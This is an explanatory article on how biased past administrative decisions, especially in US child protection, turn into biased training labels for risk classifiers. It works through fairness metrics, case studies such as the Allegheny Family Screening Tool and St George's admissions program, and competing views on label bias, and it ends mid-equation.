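# Historical Bias in Training Labels: How Past Administrative Decisions Make Classifiers Unfair

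## How a caseworker's decision becomes a training label

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as high-risk and low-risk families, using patterns learned from past cases with recorded answers. Those answers are the training labels. In a public agency, they usually come from staff decisions: a caseworker chose to investigate a family, an investigator removed a child, or a benefits officer concluded that a claimant had committed fraud. If staff treated one group more harshly than another in the same circumstances, the labels reflect that harsher treatment, and a model that fits them well will reproduce it even if the model itself has no fault.

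Child protection in the United States is a good example of how a caseworker's decision becomes a training label, because several people make decisions about each family in turn and most of those decisions leave a record.

### One case through the records

Suppose a teacher in Michigan phones the state's child-abuse hotline about a seven-year-old who comes to school hungry and talks about nights alone at home. State laws require most professionals who meet children at work to report suspected maltreatment. *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025), the Children's Bureau's annual federal count, found that professionals made 70.9% of the reports that agencies took up in 2023. The teacher, rather than the agency, makes the first decision by choosing to call. The agency now has a *referral*, which consists of an allegation and whatever else the caller knew.

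A hotline worker, or screener, then decides whether to *screen in* the referral, which means sending it for investigation. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) reports that in Michigan, calls last about 15 minutes and screeners follow general guidelines but have substantial discretion. They screen in roughly 60% of calls. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentator's review of the federal figures, puts the national share at 47.1% in fiscal year 2024, down from 57.6% in 2017. Screeners commonly screen out referrals because the caller gave too little information or the allegation does not concern abuse or neglect.

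Screening out a referral ends the agency's involvement, and screeners do not routinely learn what became of the child. Researchers also have almost no data on these referrals. The federal child-level dataset covers only reports that reached a formal outcome, or disposition, according to its user guide, NDACAN's *National Child Abuse and Neglect Data System (NCANDS) Child File, FFY 2024* (2025). The federal government receives only state totals for screened-out referrals, and in 2023 just 46 of 52 jurisdictions supplied them.

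If the screener passes the teacher's call on, an investigator from the local office has 24 hours to start, 72 hours to meet the child and 30 days to finish. The investigator interviews the family and the caller, may read medical reports, and decides whether the evidence *substantiates* the allegation. State law sets the standard of proof. In Arkansas, the Department of Human Services' *Investigation Determination Guide* allows a "true finding" only if maltreatment is more likely than not. A worker still has to apply the standard, and Vermont policy lists the worker's judgment among the factors in the decision. About 75% of Michigan's investigations are closed as unsubstantiated. Some states send lower-risk families to a separate *alternative response* track, where staff offer services and make no finding about maltreatment.

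According to NDACAN, each child's entry has room for up to four allegations, each with its own finding, and an overall finding for the report, which is the highest level that any child on the report received. If a report covers three siblings and the investigator substantiates one allegation about one of them, all three entries show the report as substantiated. Unsubstantiated cases can be hard to trace afterwards because some states' laws forbid the agency to keep data that identify the family.

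The last step is removal, which Michigan's policy reserves mainly for children at imminent risk of maltreatment at home. Investigators fill in a 22-question risk form, but many of the questions are subjective, and Baron and colleagues cite ethnographic research in which investigators often adjusted the answers to match what they already believed. An investigator who wants to remove a child asks a supervisor to petition the court. The decision legally belongs to the judge, who can order a removal or affirm one the agency has already made, according to the Children's Bureau's *How the Child Welfare System Works* (2020). But supervisors and judges in Michigan rarely disagree with the investigator, so an entry that looks like a court's ruling is mostly one official's judgment. About 3.5% of investigations end in foster care. At these rates, a thousand calls lead to about 600 investigations, 150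 substantiated findings and 21 removals.

How far such entries depend on policy is easiest to see by comparing states. In 2024 New Jersey recorded 1.2 child victims per 1,000 children and Maine 15.4. Child Welfare Monitor thinks it unlikely that Maine has more than ten times as much maltreatment, which seems a safe bet. The rules also move over time: New York recently raised its standard of proof from "some credible evidence" to "a fair preponderance of the evidence", and Texas narrowed its definition of neglect. Both states cite these changes to explain why they now count fewer victims. (The national share of children with unsubstantiated findings barely moved between 2018 and 2024, so stricter standards may not explain the wider decline.)

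### Need, records and the gap between them

Four symbols are enough for most of what follows.

- Y* is *true need*, the condition the agency cares about. Here Y* = 1 if the child would suffer abuse or neglect at home, and 0 otherwise.
- Y is the *recorded label*, the entry in the administrative file that the classifier learns to predict.
- A is the group a person belongs to, such as a racial group.
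- X stands for the features, meaning everything the classifier may use to make its prediction: the child's age, the type of allegation, earlier reports about the family.

Baron and colleagues define Y* as what would happen if the child stayed at home, which nobody observes in full. Y* is about the future, while a substantiated finding is mostly about the past. The two can differ even when the investigator gets everything right, because a parent who neglected a child last month may not do so again.

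Staff decisions enter the data in different ways, which call for different remedies. Sometimes *the decision is itself the label*. For example, an agency may train a classifier on its screeners' past choices so that the software can recommend which calls to screen in. The classifier learns to predict what the screeners would have decided, so if they more readily screened in calls about Black families, its recommendations will reproduce that difference.

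More often the agency wants to predict maltreatment but cannot observe it, so it uses a *proxy label*, a recorded event that stands in for true need. Removal from home is a common choice, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a risk model used at a Pennsylvania county's hotline since 2016, relies on it. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness On The Ground*, describe a well-known example from health care, in which an algorithm used patients' costs as a proxy for their need for care, although African-American patients incurred lower costs than white patients at the same level of need. Even if every cost figure was accurate, cost was the wrong label for need. Baron and colleagues use a new investigation within six months as their proxy for future maltreatment, which happens only if somebody phones and a screener screens in the call, though they report similar results with a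 range of other proxies.

Decisions also determine whose outcomes can be observed. Once the agency removes a child, nobody can find out whether that child would have come to harm at home. Statisticians use the term *selective labels* for outcomes that are visible only when an earlier decision went one way. The number of missing outcomes depends on the label. If Y is later maltreatment at home, the missing cases are the removed children, about 3.5% of Michigan's investigations. If Y is a substantiated finding, the missing cases include every call that screeners turned away, roughly 40% of all calls. A developer who codes all the children in those calls as "not maltreated" turns the screeners' decisions into labels.

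### Label bias and what resembles it

*Label bias* is error in the recorded labels that differs between groups. In symbols, it exists when

P(Y = 1 | Y* = y, A = a)

takes different values for different groups a, with y held fixed. The expression reads: the probability that the file has a positive entry, given the person's true need and group. There are two ways to go wrong. Staff can record a problem where none exists (Y = 1 when Y* = 0), or miss one that does (Y = 0 when Y* = 1), and label bias can affect either error or both. Usage varies in the literature. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, apply the term to any imperfectly observed outcome, though their main example is a group difference: police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence. Bakalar and colleagues treat a badly chosen label as a separate problem. Under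 the definition here, a proxy counts as biased whenever it differs between groups at equal need, whatever the reason.

An invented example shows why label bias is hard to spot. Two groups each have 1,000 children, of whom 100 are truly in need. In each group, investigators correctly record 60 of those 100 as in need. Among the 900 children who are not in need, they wrongly record 5% as in need in Group 1 and 10% in Group 2. The files therefore contain 105 positive entries for Group 1 (60 plus 45) and 150 for Group 2 (60 plus 90). Group 2 appears to have over 40% more children in need, although the true number is the same in both groups.

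Now suppose that investigators have the same error rates in both groups, catching 60% of real cases and wrongly recording 5% of the rest, but that 182 children in Group 2 are in need instead of 100. The files again contain 105 and 150 positive entries. Because the recorded totals are the same in both situations, telling them apart requires an outside measure of need or an assumption about how the errors arise.

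Four different things, then, can sit behind a gap or an error in the records, and child protection has examples of each.

In one example of *label bias*, families leave a nine-year-old alone for an evening and the children are equally safe, but investigators substantiate neglect more often when the family is Black.

*Random label error* occurs when, for example, a clerk enters the wrong code in 2% of files, regardless of the family. Such errors make the labels noisier for everyone and make real gaps look smaller. In the second version of the invented example, a true difference of 8.2 percentage points was recorded as 4.5.

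Labels can differ between regions because need differs. If an opioid epidemic hits one region but not another, more children in the first go without care. Child Welfare Monitor presumes that a difference of this kind explains West Virginia's high rate in 2024, when 90.4 of every 1,000 children received an investigation or alternative response. The difference in need may well have unjust causes, but the labels that reflect it are accurate.

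*A statistical artefact*: a gap that comes from how somebody samples, estimates or summarises the data, and that can appear even when every label is correct. The sibling rule in the federal file can produce one. An analyst who counts children by the overall finding on their report, and not by the finding on each child, will overcount victims in large families. Any group with more children per household will then seem to have more maltreatment, although no investigator made a mistake. (If a developer trains a classifier on that same column, the artefact becomes a label error.)

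Experiments suggest that label bias deserves more attention than it gets. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) added bias to the training data of seven datasets and tested the resulting classifiers on clean data. They created label bias by changing a chosen share of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable, and underrepresentation by deleting members of that group. Label bias did more harm than underrepresentation, especially when group membership was easy to infer from the features. Because the researchers added the bias themselves, the experiments measure its effect on a classifier but not how much of it real case files contain.

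### Measures of fairness, and what they are measured against

Ŷ = 1 means the classifier flags a case, and S is the risk score the flag is based on. The usual measures are as follows.

- The *base rate* is the share of a group that is positive. It can refer to true need, P(Y* = 1 | A = a), or to the recorded label, P(Y = 1 | A = a), and in the first invented example the two give opposite answers about whether the groups differ.
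- *Statistical parity* holds when the classifier flags every group at the same rate: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is equal for all a.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of truly negative cases that the classifier flags. In practice analysts compute it as P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a).
- *Equalised odds* holds when the false positive rate and the true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), are both the same in every group.
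- *Calibration* holds when a given score means the same thing for everyone: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) is equal for all a.
- An *unwarranted disparity* is a difference in decision rates between groups among people with the same true need. With D = 1 for a decision to intervene, it is the difference between groups in P(D = 1 | Y* = y, A = a).

Statistical parity uses no label, while unwarranted disparity depends on true need, Y*, and so takes a lot of work to estimate. The false positive rate, equalised odds and calibration should also be measured against Y*, but analysts normally use the recorded label, Y, because that is what they have. Bakalar and colleagues point out that this treats the recorded labels as ground truth.

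A classifier that perfectly predicted the records in the first invented example would make no errors against Y in either group, so it would satisfy equalised odds and calibration and would pass an audit. Measured against Y*, however, it would wrongly flag 5% of the children without need in Group 1 and 10% in Group 2. Of the children it flagged, 57% in Group 1 would be in need, compared with only 40% in Group 2.

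Neither passing nor failing a fairness test proves whether the labels are biased. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that a classifier can fail even if the labels are correct and it applies one threshold to accurate scores, because false positive rates will generally differ between groups when the spread of risk differs.

### Three views

Some people argue that a classifier trained on unequal decisions learns to treat those decisions as correct and repeats the inequality in new cases. Others argue that many of the gaps people attribute to biased labels come from real differences in need or from statistical effects. Still others argue that a classifier can treat people more equally than the staff whose decisions it learned from, even when those decisions were biased.

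The views are not strictly incompatible, and someone could accept each of them for a different agency. They differ on questions of fact: whether staff decided unequally when need was equal, whether anyone can separate label bias from statistical artefacts in social-service records, whether correcting the labels removes the unfairness, and whether families receive more equal treatment than before once an agency gives its staff a classifier they can overrule.

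## The view that biased decisions make biased classifiers

Training rewards a classifier only for agreeing with its labels. People who hold the first view conclude that neither more data nor a better algorithm will make it fairer than the staff decisions it learned from. They also think the usual audits will miss the problem, because those audits compare the classifier's output with records of the same decisions.

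### The admissions program at St George's

St George's Hospital Medical School in London had this problem in the 1980s. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, had written a program to choose which applicants to interview, partly to save work and partly to make the choices more consistent. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) report in *A blot on the profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial, that Franglen studied how the admissions staff chose applicants, then adjusted the program until, by 1979, its gradings had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

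The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Women and people from ethnic minorities then had a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. In 1986, two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced Britain's Race Relations Act. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of the roughly 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or origin.

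Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no new bias and merely reflected what was "already in the system". By the standard its designer had chosen, agreement with the panel, it worked very well. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, gives some idea of the attitudes at the school: colleagues warned that poor-quality students from ethnic minorities would now overrun it. (This is one participant's memory, published more than thirty years later.)

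St George's also had a better record of admitting minority students than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. But nobody knew what share of applicants came from minorities, so these figures are weak evidence of how the school treated minority applicants.

The program used surname and birthplace directly, so anyone who read the code could have found the bias, although most of the staff did not know what the program contained. Bias is harder to find in modern cases because developers usually leave race out. Holders of this view reply that other features can reveal race almost as well.

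### Cost in place of illness

At St George's, the selectors' decisions were the label. A proxy label can do similar damage even if no official judged a case unfairly, as with the health-care algorithm that used costs in place of need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's scores for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital used the scores to pick patients for a programme of extra help with complex conditions.

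The researchers compared the scores with the patients' health as well as with their costs. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, the level at which the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

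Black and white patients with the same score from the algorithm went on to have roughly the same costs, so an audit of its cost predictions would have found little wrong. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers could detect this disparity only because they had a separate record of illness, which few social-service agencies have.

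### An audit that finds nothing

In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 families each contain 100 families that are actually in need. In group one, staff record 50 of those 100 as in need, along with 18 of the other 900. In group two, staff look harder and are quicker to find fault, so they record 80 of the 100 and 45 of the other 900. The files therefore list 68 families as in need in group one (6.8%) and 125 in group two (12.5%).

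If the features contain little information about a family beyond its group, a classifier that fits these records will give every family in group one a risk of 6.8% and every family in group two a risk of 12.5%. Two families in identical circumstances, one from each group, will get scores that differ by a factor of 1.8. Richer features would spread the scores within each group, but if the classifier is calibrated to the records in both groups, the average scores will still be 6.8% and 12.5%.

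As in the earlier example of the 2,000 children, the classifier passes an audit against the records because its scores of 6.8% and 12.5% match the share of positive entries in each group. Both scores are wrong, since the true figure is 10% in each group. An auditor who compared false positive rates might notice a gap, but it would seem to follow from group two having nearly twice as many positive entries. Collecting records on a million more families would only make the estimates of 6.8% and 12.5% more precise.

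Which group is worse off depends on what a positive prediction leads to. If it leads to help, group one is worse off, because staff overlooked half of its families in need, compared with a fifth in group two. If it leads to an investigation, group two is worse off, because staff wrongly recorded a need for 5% of its families without one, compared with 2% in group one. The hospital's patients stood to gain from a high score, but a parent reported to a child-abuse hotline usually does not.

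### Which fairness constraints survive biased labels

A common remedy is to train the classifier under a fairness constraint, such as equal false positive rates. But if the labels used to enforce the constraint are biased, the classifier may not meet it in practice. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, worked out mathematically which constraints still hold in reality when imposed on biased data.

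In their model a firm, such as a lender, accepts everyone whose score *x* is above a threshold, which may differ between an advantaged group *a* and a disadvantaged group *b*. The label is 1 for people who are truly qualified, so here, unlike in child protection, a positive label is good for the person. Let γ(*x*) be the probability that a member of group *b* with score *x* is qualified. Past decision makers recognised only a fraction β of the qualified people in that group, so the data show

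γ̂(*x*) = β · γ(*x*), with β between 0 and 1.

If β is 0.8, they wrongly recorded one in five qualified members of group *b* as unqualified, at every score alike.

The people still recorded as qualified are a random sample of those who really are, so the distribution of their scores is correct. But the people recorded as unqualified now include some qualified people with good scores.

Whether a constraint satisfied on the biased records also holds in reality depends on which half of the records it uses. Statistical parity still holds because it uses no labels. Equal true positive rates also hold, because they depend only on the scores of qualified people. Equal false positive rates depend on the contaminated half, so a classifier that satisfies this constraint on the biased records will violate it in reality. Equalised odds generally fails for the same reason.

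The firm now turns away qualified people from both groups at equal rates, but this is a modest achievement. Its thresholds rise for both groups, so it turns away more qualified people than it would with correct labels.

Liao and Naghizadeh also analysed the opposite error, in which past decision makers wrongly recorded some unqualified members of the advantaged group as qualified. Equal false positive rates then survive and equal true positive rates generally do not. Of the constraints they examined, only statistical parity survives both kinds of labelling error. (If the features are mismeasured instead, for example because group *b*'s scores are all too low, statistical parity generally fails as well.)

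The result is reversed for child protection, because a positive label there means maltreatment. If staff wrongly record some children in one group as maltreated, the negative entries remain correct, but the positive entries include children who were not maltreated. Equal false positive rates then still hold, but equal true positive rates do not. This requires staff to make only one kind of error. In the example of the 2,000 families they make both, so the positive and negative entries both contain errors. Of the families without a positive entry, 50 of the 932 in group one and 20 of the 875 in group two are in need. Statistical parity would still hold in this example, but it would be a sensible goal only because the example assumes equal need.

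Experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Liao and Naghizadeh treated American credit-score data as correct, lowered the recorded repayment rates of Black borrowers and tested the resulting lending rules on the original data. Under the constraint meant to equalise false positive rates, the gap in those rates grew from below 0.01 to about 0.04, while the constraints requiring statistical parity and equal true positive rates still held. A lender with no fairness constraint would have stopped lending to Black borrowers even at fairly low levels of bias. Results on two other datasets, of incomes and of German loans, fitted the theory with one exception. The constrained classifiers were sometimes more accurate than the unconstrained one, probably because the constraint kept them from fitting the bias too closely.

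### How much bias it takes

The experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, in which label bias did more harm than underrepresentation, show that even modest label bias can have a large effect on a classifier instead of averaging out. They measured the gap between two groups' true positive rates, again with a positive label that benefits the person, such as a correct diagnosis. The table gives the average gap for four of their datasets. The last column shows how well the features reveal a person's group, from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfectly).

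| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Original data | Group deleted from training data | 20% of its positive labels flipped | All its positive labels flipped | How well features reveal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Income, women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Reoffending, African-Americans | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Employment, non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

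Flipping a fifth of the women's positive labels did as much damage as deleting every woman from the training set in the income data, and more in the X-ray data. The 20% column is the most relevant because nobody would expect an agency to get every label wrong, and a 20% error rate seems plausible for caseworkers' judgments.

In the last two rows, where the features revealed little about group membership, flipping labels barely changed the gap, and none of the changes was statistically significant. A classifier that cannot tell the groups apart cannot limit the bias to one of them. In the employment data, the advantaged group's true positive rate also fell. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the features that best predicted group membership, label bias had less effect on the gap.

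They also conclude that when labels are biased, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data altogether. With 20% of labels flipped, the gap was smaller without the group in six of eight comparisons, but most of these differences were no larger than the variation between runs. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim, that adding more people with biased labels did not reliably help the group. The "clean" test sets are also just the original data, so if those labels were already biased, the true gaps could be different.

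### The Allegheny tool

In child protection, critics most often apply this argument to the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built it for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Hotline screeners use it for reports they can choose whether to investigate, which are mostly about neglect. State law requires an investigation of any report of abuse or severe neglect, whatever the tool's score.

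Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) describes two versions of a model, one in use from August 2016 and the other from December 2018. For the second, the developers started with 82,211 records from April 2010 to July 2014, each covering one child in one report, and trained and tested the model on the 45,801 in which screeners had sent the report for investigation. The label is whether the child was removed by court order within two years. The other records were not used to fit the model, which is an example of selective labels.

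The model is a form of regression that discards features of little use, and it kept 126 features from the county's child-welfare, jail, juvenile-probation, behavioural-health and birth records. They include the number of earlier reports about the child, the months a parent has spent in the county jail, the neighbourhood's poverty rate and whether Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid for the birth. The first version also used welfare-benefit records, but the developers dropped them because the data format had changed.

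The model does not use race as a feature. The developers tested the first version with and without race, found that it made no difference to how many deaths and near-deaths the model caught, and recommended leaving it out. Black children made up 37% of the sample, and leaving race out reduced their share of the highest-risk category only from 56% to 51%. The developers acknowledged that other features, such as criminal history, are closely related to race, possibly because of institutional bias.

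The software converts each child's predicted probability into a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering 5% of the records used for testing. A score of 20 therefore places a child in the riskiest 5%. About 55% of test cases with that score ended in removal. Each report takes the highest score of any child on it, and one of three protocols applies. In the 2019 version, these were:

- *High risk*: a score above 17, with a child aged 16 or younger on the report. The default is to investigate, and a supervisor who decides otherwise has to give written reasons. This covered 24% of reports.
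- *Low risk*: a score below 11, with every child aged 12 or older. The software recommends screening out. This covered 4%.
- *No protocol*: everything else. The screener sees the score on a scale that runs from green to red and gets no recommendation.

The county later widened the low-risk protocol to scores of up to 12 and children as young as seven. Supervisors can overrule the software, and under its first version they screened out more than a third of the children in the highest category.

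### Why the designers chose removal

The developers wrote that an ideal dataset would follow children for two years after a report, without any investigation, services or removal, but that no such dataset exists in child protection. They therefore looked for an outcome that would not simply reproduce the screeners' past choices.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services explains why the alternatives fell short. Substantiated findings were not defined in a very meaningful way for the kind of report the tool handles. Deaths and near-deaths are objective but too rare. In almost five years, only 21 children died or nearly died more than 50 days after a report. The tool's first version predicted new reports as well as removals. The developers stopped predicting new reports partly because repeated calls can come from custody disputes, and partly because reporting is the most racially disproportionate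 step in the process, so a model of future reports would overrepresent Black children. The second reason is much the same as critics' objection to predicting removals.

Removal had two points in its favour. It is the most extreme step the agency can take, so it indicates serious concern about a child. And a judge decides on it, in a hearing where the parents, children and county all have lawyers. The county considers this enough to make the outcome "reasonably independent" of its own child-welfare system.

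The second reason is weaker than it looks. Baron and colleagues found that judges in Michigan rarely disagree with the investigator. Pennsylvania may be different, but a hearing takes place only if the agency asks for one, so the judge never sees the families the agency left alone. The tool's developers granted that critics had "valid concerns" that it might predict how the system responds to a family instead of the child's underlying risk. They found that its scores were correlated with hospital records of injuries, which suggests that the tool picks up some real danger. But this correlation does not rule out label bias, because scores can track danger within each group and still be too high for one of them.

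### The audit of the Allegheny tool

In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights organisation, published *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit carried out with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit group of statisticians. The county supplied the weights of the model in use in July 2021 and records from 2010 to 2014 that were very similar to those used to train the second version. The auditors could therefore recompute the scores and test the effects of different design choices.

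Applied to the older records, the county's protocol would have labelled 33% of Black households high risk, compared with 20% of other households. (A household counts as Black if the county's data record at least one person on the report as Black.) The auditors attribute much of this gap to a later step, in which they gave each household its highest score, although critics often cite the figures as evidence of bias in the data. Before that step, when the auditors looked at children individually, similar shares of Black and non-Black families received each score, except at 1 and 20.

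They illustrate that step with an imaginary family of three children, aged 5, 10 and 15, with scores of 5, 10 and 18. The call is about the five-year-old, who has the lowest score, but the whole family counts as high risk because of the oldest child's score. Household size does not explain the racial gap, since Black households scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children.

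Some features also affect Black families far more often. Someone on the report had been on juvenile probation in 27% of Black households, compared with 9% of other households. For the county jail, the figures were 65% and 40%. The auditors retrained the model without the juvenile-probation data, and it ranked children almost as well as before. The chance that the model ranked a child whom the agency later removed above one whom the agency did not remove fell from 73.9% to 73.7%.

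Yet removing such features narrowed the gap only slightly. Among reports naming five or more people, the model would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of other households, a difference of 17.4 percentage points. When the auditors retrained it without the features that stay with a person for life, such as ever having been in jail, the difference was still 15.6 points. Most of the gap must therefore come from the remaining features, the labels or real differences in need. The auditors had no measure of true need, so they could not tell how much each contributed.

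The ACLU's more fundamental objection is that the label the tool predicts is the agency's own future action, so it is unclear what would count as an "error" by the tool. If investigators remove Black children more readily than other children with equal need, high scores for Black children will be correct more often, because every removal counts as a success for the model. The auditors add that the tool now influences the outcomes used to judge it. A high score makes an investigation more likely, which makes a removal more likely, and the removal then seems to confirm the score.

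This feedback loop is a problem for later versions and evaluations, but it cannot have distorted the labels used to train the second version. The developers stopped following those children on 31 July 2016, before the county introduced the tool in August, so any bias in those labels came from people.

One of the county's own results can be read in two ways, depending on whether one trusts the label. When the developers compared scores with removals, they found signs that non-Black children's scores were slightly too high relative to Black children's. If removals are a reliable label, the tool is, if anything, lenient towards Black families. But someone who holds the first view would also expect this result if the county had been removing Black children too readily, because the developers measured the scores against those same removals.

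## The view that many gaps come from real differences or from the statistics

People who hold the second view accept that biased decisions can produce biased labels, but they object to inferring from a gap in a classifier's output that its labels are faulty. A classifier may flag one group more often because more of that group's members are in need, or because of the model's design or the method used to compare groups. If the labels are sound, an agency that "corrects" them will introduce errors, which in child protection can leave children in danger.

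### Poverty and need

American agencies record maltreatment of Black children at nearly twice the rate for white children. Drake, Jolley and colleagues (2011), in *Racial Bias in Child Protection*, compare two explanations for this gap. In the *risk model*, Black families are more often poor, poverty leads to more maltreatment, and the records reflect this. In the *bias model*, protective features of Black family life cancel out the effect of poverty, so actual maltreatment rates are equal, and biased reporting or casework creates the recorded gap.

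Nobody had a reliable count of actual maltreatment by race, so the researchers looked at other harms, such as infant deaths, that poverty makes more likely but that are recorded with little reliance on a caseworker's judgment. For each measure, they divided the rate for Black or Hispanic children by the rate for white children. The figures below are for 2006 to 2008.

| Measure | Black rate ÷ white rate | Hispanic rate ÷ white rate |
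|---|---|---|
| Poverty (all ages) | 2.87 | 2.70 |
| Infant deaths | 2.37 | 1.05 |
| Birth before 32 weeks | 2.56 | 1.13 |
| Birth weight below 2.5 kg | 1.92 | 0.96 |
| Infant homicide through maltreatment | 2.40 | no figure |
| Recorded maltreatment, all types | 1.84 | 1.13 |
| Recorded physical abuse | 2.46 | 1.01 |

The Black-to-white ratio was lower for recorded maltreatment than for infant deaths, but it should have been higher if agencies greatly over-recorded maltreatment in Black families. Hispanic families were nearly as likely as Black families to be poor, yet their rates of infant death and recorded maltreatment were both close to those of white families, so the records again matched the pattern of actual harm.

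Drake, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Racial/Ethnic Differences in Child Protective Services Reporting, Substantiation and Placement*, made a similar comparison for 2005 to 2019. The ratio of Black to white reports stayed below 2, while the ratios for poverty, single parenthood, teenage births and adults without a high-school degree ranged from 2 to about 3. Most of the harms they examined also had higher ratios than reports did, although accidental deaths had a similar one. (They left out Pennsylvania because of problems with its data, so the results do not cover the county that uses the Allegheny tool.)

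These comparisons assume that maltreatment responds to poverty in roughly the way infant death does, which the 2011 paper concedes may seem "a leap" to some readers. The poverty ratio is also too high a benchmark. In 2008, 24.7% of Black people and 8.6% of white people were poor, a ratio of 2.87. If this were the only difference between the groups, and poor families maltreated children at five times the rate of other families, maltreatment would be about 1.5 times as common among Black children. The ratio would be lower than 2.87 because most families in both groups are not poor. Poverty alone would produce the recorded ratio of 1.84 only if the rate in poor families were about ten times that in other families. A recorded ratio below 2.87 is therefore compatible with substantial over-recording.

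The comparison with infant deaths avoids this problem because both measures are outcomes. It makes equal need across groups hard to believe, but it cannot show how much of the recorded gap comes from differences in need.

### Poverty and surveillance

Critics reply that poverty also puts families under observation. Slides from the Institute for Research on Poverty (2024) show that poverty can lead to a report through a higher risk of neglect or through surveillance. The Center for the Study of Social Policy's *Systemically Neglected* (2025), an advocacy report, attributes the number of families of colour in the system to surveillance, policing and vague definitions of maltreatment. Either a higher risk of neglect or more surveillance would make poor families more likely to have a record, so a correlation between poverty and reports is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

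*Getting Eyes in the Home* describes how the second route works in Connecticut, drawing on Fong's observations of investigations and interviews with mothers, investigators and the professionals who had made the reports. Teachers, doctors and social-service staff often reported families without thinking a child was in imminent danger. They could not solve the family's problems themselves and hoped that an agency with the power to both help and compel would do better. Investigators frequently thought these cases did not need child protection. Nationally, agencies do not substantiate the allegations for 83% of the children they investigate. A classifier trained to predict new reports would learn which families professionals want help with, as well as which children are unsafe.

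Poverty can also look like neglect. Thomas and Waldfogel (2022), in *What kind of "poverty" predicts CPS contact*, call it "labeling bias" when an observer mistakes hardship for maltreatment. In data on families from 20 large cities, they found that differences in income explained some of the racial inequality in contact with child protective services, but differences in material hardship, such as going without food or medical care, did not. This counts against a simple account in which Black families have more contact because their children more often go without. According to Gupta-Kagan (2024), in *Distinguishing Family Poverty from Child Neglect*, the law fails to separate poverty from neglect. If so, people can disagree about which children are truly in need even when they agree on all the facts.

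*Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment* (Drake, Jonson-Reid and Kim, 2017) tested parts of the surveillance argument by following 825,763 children in 44 states for three years after a first report. If contact with services greatly inflated reporting, mental-health and social-service staff should be the sole source of many later reports. They were the sole source for fewer than 10% of the children with a later report. Among families who received services, surveillance added an estimated 4.5% to later reports after three months and 1.8% after three years.

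This is good evidence against the common claim in research on home-visiting programmes that surveillance raises reports by half or more. It is weaker evidence against critics of child protection, because every child in the study already had a report and the researchers compared families with and without services, not poor families with richer ones.

Drake, in *Child Maltreatment and Poverty*, a set of slides, adds two findings about poor families in general. First, professionals make a smaller share of the reports in poorer areas. If poor families were reported more because they met more professionals, one would expect that share to be larger. But the share could fall even while professionals reported more families, if neighbours and relatives increased their reports faster. Second, poor children with a report go on to have worse outcomes than poor children without one. Reporters must therefore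 be noticing something besides poverty, but they could still apply a stricter standard to Black families.

Need probably differs between the groups, and surveillance probably adds to the recorded gap, but nobody has measured how much. Population ratios cannot show whether staff also decide differently when need is equal.

### Unequal base rates

If need differs between two groups, a classifier can have very different false positive rates in them for purely arithmetical reasons, even when every label is correct.

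Let p be a group's base rate, TPR the true positive rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. As shares of the whole group:

- correctly flagged cases make up p × TPR;
- all flagged cases make up p × TPR / PPV, because PPV is the correctly flagged share of them;
- wrongly flagged cases make up the difference, p × TPR × (1 − PPV) / PPV.

Dividing the last quantity by 1 − p, the share of the group that is truly negative, gives the false positive rate (FPR):

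FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2022) credits this equation to Chouldechova. Suppose two groups of 1,000 families each have base rates of 20% and 10%, and a classifier has a PPV of 0.5 and a TPR of 0.6 in both. In the first group, it finds 120 of the 200 families in need and wrongly flags another 120, or 15% of the 800 families without need. In the second, it finds 60 of the 100 families in need and wrongly flags another 60, or 6.7% of the 900 without need. Families without need are more than twice as likely to be investigated in the first group, although a flag is equally reliable in both.

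The equation implies that PPV, TPR and FPR can all be equal across groups only if the base rates are the same or the classifier makes no mistakes. This incompatibility was behind the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Its designers aimed for equal PPV, and critics then found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

Statistical parity has a similar conflict with equalised odds. The share of a group that a classifier flags is

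p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

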